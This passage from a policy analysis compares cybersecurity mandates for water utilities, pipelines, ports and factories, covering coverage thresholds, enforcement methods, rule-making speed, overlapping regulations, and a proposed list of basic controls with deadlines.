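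Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can pay for factories' CMMC work, according to CSIS. Project Spectrum, the Pentagon's free advice service for small suppliers, had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, about 11 percent of all suppliers. About 1,600 suppliers, fewer than 1 percent, use the NSA's free help with finding weaknesses and spotting attacks. This low take-up resembles the poor attendance at the cooperatives' security summits.

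Shared help for local governments has meanwhile shrunk. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gave states, towns and their utilities free warnings and monitoring, lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and now charges for membership. Volunteers such as those of DEF CON Franklin have filled part of the gap, but they have no duty to provide ongoing maintenance, such as updating firewall rules.

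There is no official estimate of how much money the water sector needs, but New York's upper figure of $150,000 a year for a system serving between 3,300 and 50,000 people allows a rough one. The US has about 8,300 systems of that size, so the upper limit for them is around $1.25 billion a year. The state and local programme spent less than that in four years, and schools and police departments shared the money. The $300 million a year that the Senate bill would authorise for drinking water would cover about a quarter of the $1.25 billion.

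The cheapest measures would cost far less. About 40,000 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. If a technician could visit one, list its equipment, disconnect unused modems and change the default passwords for $2,000, visiting all of them once would cost $80 million. The $2,000 is an assumption, and some systems would need a gateway afterwards. If each technician visited one system per working day, about 200 technicians could finish in a year.

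## Choosing a mandate: coverage, wording, checking and speed

A legislature that wants basic controls in every water plant or factory can draw on three main American models, which differ on almost every choice it would face.

| | NERC CIP | TSA pipeline directives | CISA performance goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,673 companies with high-voltage grid equipment; most local distribution is exempt | About 100 pipeline companies that TSA selects | Any owner in the 16 sectors, by choice |
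| Wording | Mostly named measures, stricter for higher impact ratings | Results, which each company turns into its own plan | Recommendations |
| Checking | Regional auditors and FERC | TSA approves plans and inspects; companies test their own measures | None, though CISA scans the networks of owners who ask |
| Penalty | More than $1.5 million per violation per day at most | Civil penalties | None |
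| Cost | About $34,000 per small company over three years for the newest low-impact rules | About $78,000 a year per company for paperwork alone | Whatever the owner chooses to spend |
| Time from trigger to binding duty | More than four years, from the 2003 blackout to the first standards | Three weeks, from the Colonial attack to the first directive | Never binding; 15 months from President Biden's memorandum to the full set of goals |

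The cost figures aren't directly comparable because the CIP figure includes equipment and the TSA figure doesn't. TSA acted far faster than NERC but covers far fewer companies. The goals apply to everyone but are voluntary. No federal tool both requires these controls and covers companies broadly.

### Coverage

Most mandates exempt small operators, because a regulator with few inspectors protects the most people by starting with the largest sites. The 2018 water Act exempts utilities serving 3,300 people or fewer, and other countries set much higher thresholds. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to water suppliers serving at least 200,000 people, and Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act applies to water utilities with at least 100,000 connections.

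These thresholds suit attacks on one utility at a time. In July 2026 attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota at once. A New York utility serving 51,000 people must monitor its network and put a qualified person in charge of security, but thirty utilities serving the same total, each in a town the size of Braham, would have no duties under the state's drinking water rule. Federal law doesn't require sewage utilities even to assess their security, though the attackers also got into controllers at 14 sewer lift stations in Plymouth, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

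A rule can cover small sites without treating them like large ones if its requirements depend on outside connections rather than the size of the town. NERC's remote access rules already work this way for medium-impact substations. Under a similar water rule, a village whose pumps have no outside link would only have to confirm that.

Governments can also regulate the companies that small sites share. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the 2018 regulations to medium and large firms that manage other organisations' systems, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. Fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Parliament began debating the bill in January 2026, but most of the new duties need further regulations before they take effect. An integrator that looks after the pumps of 40 towns might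 be covered, and correcting its standard design once would be much cheaper than inspecting every town.

For factories, the main model is the EU's NIS2 Directive. It covers most organisations with at least 50 staff or more than about €10 million in turnover across 18 sectors, including food, chemical, machinery and vehicle manufacturing. A German machine builder with 80 workers can have security duties that an American one with 8,000 does not. A village waterworks with five staff is usually exempt, as in the United States.

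NIS2 only takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not finished passing theirs. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and covers about 29,500 organisations, nearly 18 times as many as NERC CIP covers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive.

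The Coast Guard's 2025 cybersecurity rule applies to US-flagged ships, offshore platforms and waterfront facilities that already needed a security plan under a 2002 law. It therefore added duties but did not cover any new companies, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Coverage depends on location, so a chemical plant with a regulated dock needs a cybersecurity plan under the rule, but the same plant a few miles inland would not.

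The rule also has a gap for foreign ships. According to *The VL Prosperity Breach* (Martin, 2026), the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two Texas-bound tankers in August 2026 after signs of cyberattacks on them. Very few large oil tankers fly the US flag, so the rule would not require most ships like these to have a cybersecurity plan.

The inland chemical works may once have had a federal security regulator. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to have approved security plans covering both physical security and cybersecurity. About 3,200 sites were covered by the end. The House voted almost unanimously to renew the programme in July 2023, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. CISA, which ran the programme, can now only offer advice. GAO found no federal cybersecurity rule specific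 to chemicals as of June 2026. TSA's directives also have an expiry date, so they too could lapse without anyone judging them ineffective.

### Wording

Naming a specific measure works best when it suits nearly every site and an inspector can check that it is in place. Changing default passwords meets both conditions. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) requires owners to change them before using any office or plant system, or to use a compensating control where that isn't feasible. The rule also requires MFA on remotely accessible plant systems. Owners can presumably meet that requirement at the gateway, so a port with an old PLC that cannot support MFA could still comply.

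The Coast Guard's rule also requires an accurate inventory of network-connected systems and a network map. If a critical system has a flaw that attackers already exploit, its owner must patch the flaw or document a substitute safeguard without delay. The Coast Guard narrowed some of its draft requirements to match CISA's voluntary performance goals, so some of those goals are now legal requirements for ports.

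Naming specific measures also helps owners with few staff. A town with two operators can follow an instruction to put the modem behind a gateway with MFA, but it would struggle to write the kind of plan that TSA expects from a pipeline company.

A rule that names the required result suits segmentation better, because one plant may need a firewall, another a data diode, and a small pumping station no outside link at all. It also suits products whose value depends on how staff set them up. Sivesind (2026) reports in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* that Coast Guard teams tested AI security software at several maritime companies in 2025. A properly configured system blocked custom attack scripts within 30 seconds, while systems left on their default settings detected none of the testers' activity. All of these companies would have complied with a rule that only required them to install such software.

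But a result can be so loosely worded that it requires very little. NIS2 asks for MFA only "where appropriate". Australia lets many infrastructure owners choose among recognised security frameworks. One of them, the Essential Eight, includes MFA but not network segmentation, and the Australian government designed it for internet-connected office networks. A utility that chooses it may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of its duties without separating the network that controls its pumps from the one its billing office uses. The American chemical programme was weaker still in this respect, because Congress barred officials from rejecting a plan for lacking any particular measure.

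Rules that name specific measures go out of date. The CIP update for virtual machines, for example, doesn't take effect until July 2028. A rule lasts longer if it describes the measure without specifying the technology. A ban on making controllers reachable from the public internet would have made sense twenty years ago and probably still will in twenty years.

### Checking

Regulators can rely on the owner's word, scan from outside or send someone to look. Each method suits different controls.

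| Control | Owner's statement | Scan from outside | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposed devices | Covers only connections the owner knows about | Good for listed addresses; often misses cellular modems | Good, if the inspector opens the cabinets |
| MFA on remote access | Weak, since "yes" may mean some logins | Finds the login page but not the second factor | Good, by trying a login |
| No default passwords | Weak | None, unless the owner permits test logins | Good |
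| Asset inventory | Shows only that a list exists | None | Good, by comparing a sample with the equipment |
| Network segmentation | Weak | None | Partial; a full test needs a specialist |

Owners' own statements that they comply are the cheapest form of checking and have the worst record, as the Pentagon found with its research contractors. Penalties for false statements deter lying, but they don't help when an owner has forgotten about a modem.

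Scanning can cover tens of thousands of sites every week with few staff, but it often misses cellular modems. A regulator could find some of these modems by requiring owners to list the data lines they pay for and contractors to declare the lines they install. Site visits find the most but are slow, and most state water inspectors know little about networks.

The Coast Guard combines several checks. Owners must submit a plan for approval, audit it every year and pay for a simulated break-in whenever they renew it. They must also send the Coast Guard a letter listing every weakness the testers found. This is thorough, but every first plan is due by 16 July 2027. MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026) quotes a security consultant who expects a bottleneck. He sells help with compliance, but a single deadline for the whole industry does make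 a bottleneck likely. He also puts the maximum fine at $43,527, which could be less than a large terminal would spend on segmentation. The power to keep a ship out of port is probably a stronger deterrent.

Under NIS2, checking is lightest where the directive adds the most new coverage. Large energy and water companies face regular audits. Most manufacturers are in a lower category, which the authorities check only after evidence of a problem. Australia relies mainly on an annual report approved by the company's board. Since late 2024, its government has also been able to order a company to correct a seriously deficient risk programme.

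### Evidence of effect

No one can yet measure the effect of the Coast Guard's rule, because most of its duties have not started. As a baseline, Sivesind reports that the service's cyber command, drawing on 42 operations, found terminal software with login pages open to the internet and with missing or poor segmentation from ordinary office traffic. Reported maritime incidents rose 17 percent, but reporting became compulsory in July 2025, so some of that rise may only reflect better reporting.

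The timing of national NIS2 laws gives mixed evidence on whether the directive reduced exposure. Belgium's law took effect in October 2024, and exposure of the Modbus protocol fell sharply there during 2025. Portugal did not enact its law until December 2025, and its exposure rose sharply that year. Both trends are what one would expect if the laws worked. But France, which had still not passed its law at the end of 2025, is among the three countries behind most of Europe's overall decline. Internet providers or national security agencies may have done more to reduce exposure there than the directive did.

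Britain's government reviewed its 2018 regulations in 2022 and reported that operators had improved their security, though the review relied heavily on self-reporting by operators and regulators. There appear to be no public figures on whether Australia's duties have reduced exposure or damage.

### Speed

The table shows the time from each rule's first public step to the date its main duties become binding. The starting points differ because NERC, unlike most agencies, publishes its drafting work from the beginning.

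| Rule | First public step | Duties bind | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA's first pipeline directive | Colonial attack, May 2021 | May 2021 | 3 weeks |
| New York's drinking water rule | Draft, July 2025 | January 2027 | About 1½ years |
| Coast Guard rule | Draft, February 2024 | July 2027, for security plans | Nearly 3½ years |
| NIS2 | Proposal, December 2020 | October 2024, where states met the deadline | Nearly 4 years |
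| Low-impact grid sites (CIP-003-11) | Drafting, March 2023 | July 2029 | More than 6 years |
| TSA's permanent pipeline rule | Call for comments, 2022 | Not final | About 4 years so far |
| CISA's incident reporting rule | Act of Congress, March 2022 | Not final | More than 4½ years so far |

AI is advancing faster than all but the first of these. If the current gap holds, freely downloadable models will match today's best closed ones at hacking within about seven months. Even New York's relatively quick rule took longer than that. Ordinary rule-making is therefore too slow to respond to each new attack technique, and has to require controls that will still be useful when the techniques change.

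Politics and money cause some of the delay. CISA had planned to finish the incident reporting rule in May 2026 but cancelled public meetings that spring when its funding lapsed, according to GAO, and then aimed for September. Emergency orders avoid most of this delay, but they also lead to mistakes, and TSA had to rewrite its second directive within a year. Neither CISA nor the EPA has a comparable power over water systems or factories.

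Much of the remaining delay is the time allowed for compliance, which regulators could shorten more than they do. A utility may need years to buy and install firewalls at hundreds of sites, but it can unplug a modem much sooner. Yet most rules set deadlines that suit the slowest tasks. The Coast Guard required training within six months of its rule taking effect but gave owners two years to submit the plan that covers default passwords.

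### Overlapping rules and missing ones

Industry groups argue that companies already face too many cybersecurity rules. GAO counted 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies as of June 2026. Of these, 48 require companies to report incidents, 52 to submit plans or technical information, and 25 to submit audits or assessments. Companies told GAO that reporting an attack to several agencies takes time away from responding to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some companies said their security staff spend up to half their time on compliance.

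Twelve of the 117 are separate parts of NERC CIP, and others include rules on railway bridges and blood-testing devices in which security is a minor provision. GAO called rules "potentially duplicative" when they contain the same type of reporting duty, so the count doesn't show how many companies are subject to two of them. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear how many facilities would face overlapping duties under the Coast Guard, TSA and CISA rules.

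The complaint is strongest for incident reporting, and banks have the best case, since 15 of the 19 financial rules require such reports. Energy companies have a weaker case because only two of the 19 energy rules require them, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Ampyx Cyber adds that NERC received 16 incident reports from the whole industry in the first four years of its current reporting standard, none serious enough to meet NERC's definition of a reportable incident. Utilities can also use one Energy Department form for both energy rules that require reports.

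The companies on GAO's panels were not typical either. Associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers held the energy seats on the July 2026 panel, so cooperatives and town utilities had no representative.

CISA's pending rule would add to the overlap, at least at first. It implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires covered organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The White House had not cleared the final text by 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

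The estimated cost to industry is $1.4 billion over 11 years, or an average of about $400 a year for each of 316,000 organisations. In return, CISA would learn about attacks on factories that nobody now has to report. The draft would have covered only water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so a smaller town like Braham would not have to tell CISA about an attack.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The 2024 draft excused companies that already make a "substantially similar" report to another agency. Lawmakers and companies complained that hardly any existing report would qualify. The exception also requires a formal agreement between the agencies, and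 negotiating one with each regulator could take years.

The Congressional Research Service describes a simpler remedy called reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's finding that a company complies. For example, if the Coast Guard had approved a dockside pipeline terminal's plan, the terminal would not need a second assessment from TSA. Each agency could keep its own rules, which a common set of definitions would not allow. A Senate bill, S. 1875, would create a committee to align rules, but agencies could ignore its advice, and the bill would not change existing regulations.

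Seven of the 16 sectors, including water, chemicals and critical manufacturing, have no rule of their own on GAO's list. Food and agriculture has one, which covers West Coast fisheries. GAO warns that the list may be incomplete, and it excludes statutes such as the 2018 water Act. Still, banks, health companies and transport operators face many rules, while a typical food factory faces hardly any. A mandate for basic controls in the sectors without their own rules would duplicate little. Its drafters could avoid most new overlap by accepting existing audits and using CISA's report form.

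### A short list with near deadlines

One design would put the duties that outsiders can check first and allow more time for the rest. The dates below are illustrative.

| Duty | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|
| List every public internet address and data line, including contractors' | 30 days | Compare with phone bills and scan results |
| No PLC or operator screen open to the public internet | 90 days | Weekly outside scan |
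| Patch gateway flaws that attackers are exploiting | 14 days after a warning | Outside scan, where it can read the software version |
| MFA at every remote entrance | 6 months | Test login from outside |
| No default passwords | 6 months for devices with a remote link, 18 months for the rest | Test login on a visit |
| Complete asset inventory | 18 months | Pick ten devices on site and look for them on the list |
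| Plant separated from the office network | 3 years | Disconnect the office for a shift, then review the firewall rules |

The first six duties require specific measures, and the last requires a result. An inspector without specialist training can see whether the pumps keep running with the office network unplugged. This test doesn't prove that the firewall would stop an intruder, so someone also has to read the firewall's rules.

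#### A small water system

In a town of 1,700 people, one technician could probably meet most of the early duties in a day or two. At the $2,000 per visit assumed earlier, this would cost a little over $1 per resident, plus the price of a gateway if the operators still need remote access. The inventory would take a few more hours. If the plant has no link to the town office, it already meets the last duty.

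The first objection is that the duties would need a new federal or state law, now that the EPA's 2023 memorandum has failed. The second is that a scan report is useless to a town where nobody understands it, so the regulator would have to phone and perhaps send help. The third is cost. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, wants Congress to put at least $3 billion into state and local security grants. A small part of that would pay for one visit to each of the 40,000 smallest systems.

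A town utility would pay a fine out of the same water bills that should fund the gateway, so a regulator would do better to order the repair and help with it. Fines make more sense for an owner that refuses to make the repair, or for a contractor that reconnects the modem.

#### A gas pipeline

A company that TSA has designated already has an approved plan covering most of this list. The list would add regular scanning and a fixed deadline for default passwords, which the directive lacks. Smaller pipeline companies, which have no such plan, would gain much more.

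The separate deadlines for passwords are based on TSA's experience in 2021. If a company has 300 valve and compressor stations and its crews can visit three a day, visiting them all takes 100 working days, or about five months. That would be impossible in 90 days but easy within 18 months, during routine maintenance.

Operators would object to a second regulator. Reciprocity would address this if the second regulator accepted TSA's approval as proof of compliance with the duties it covers. Operators would also object to filing a list of their internet addresses, since an attacker who stole it would have a map of the whole industry. That risk is modest because attackers can already find most of those addresses with a scanning service. The list of unexposed data lines would need the most protection, since a scan would not find them.

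#### A factory

A food plant with 120 workers might have machines from a dozen makers, each with its own remote connection for repairs. Six months is enough to route those connections through one gateway if the makers cooperate, but some may say that the change voids the warranty. Product rules or contracts would have to deal with that. A three-year deadline for segmenting the network gives the plant two or three annual shutdowns to do the work.

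No federal agency now has the power or the inspectors to check such a plant. CISA could do the scanning, but it has lost almost a third of its staff, and someone would still have to follow up on the results. The case for a mandate is also weaker than for water, because shoppers can usually buy another brand. It is stronger where a few plants supply everyone. In 2022, closing one Michigan infant formula factory over contamination left parents across the country searching for formula. Lawmakers could apply the ban on exposed controllers to every factory, but limit the slower and more expensive duties to plants like that one and to makers of products such as water-treatment chemicals.

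#### Objections to the list itself

Woods and Seymour's doubts about laws that require specific controls apply here, because owners may fix what the scanner can detect and neglect the rest. The site visits are meant to prevent this, but they would come later and reach fewer places. If the list worked, attackers would also turn to the gateways, and a capable AI model may find flaws in them that no patch yet fixes. For up to three years, some plants would have secure gateways but little protection behind them. During that time, the cheapest protections are ones that attackers cannot change over a network, such as leaving a PLC's key switch in "run" and practising manual operation.
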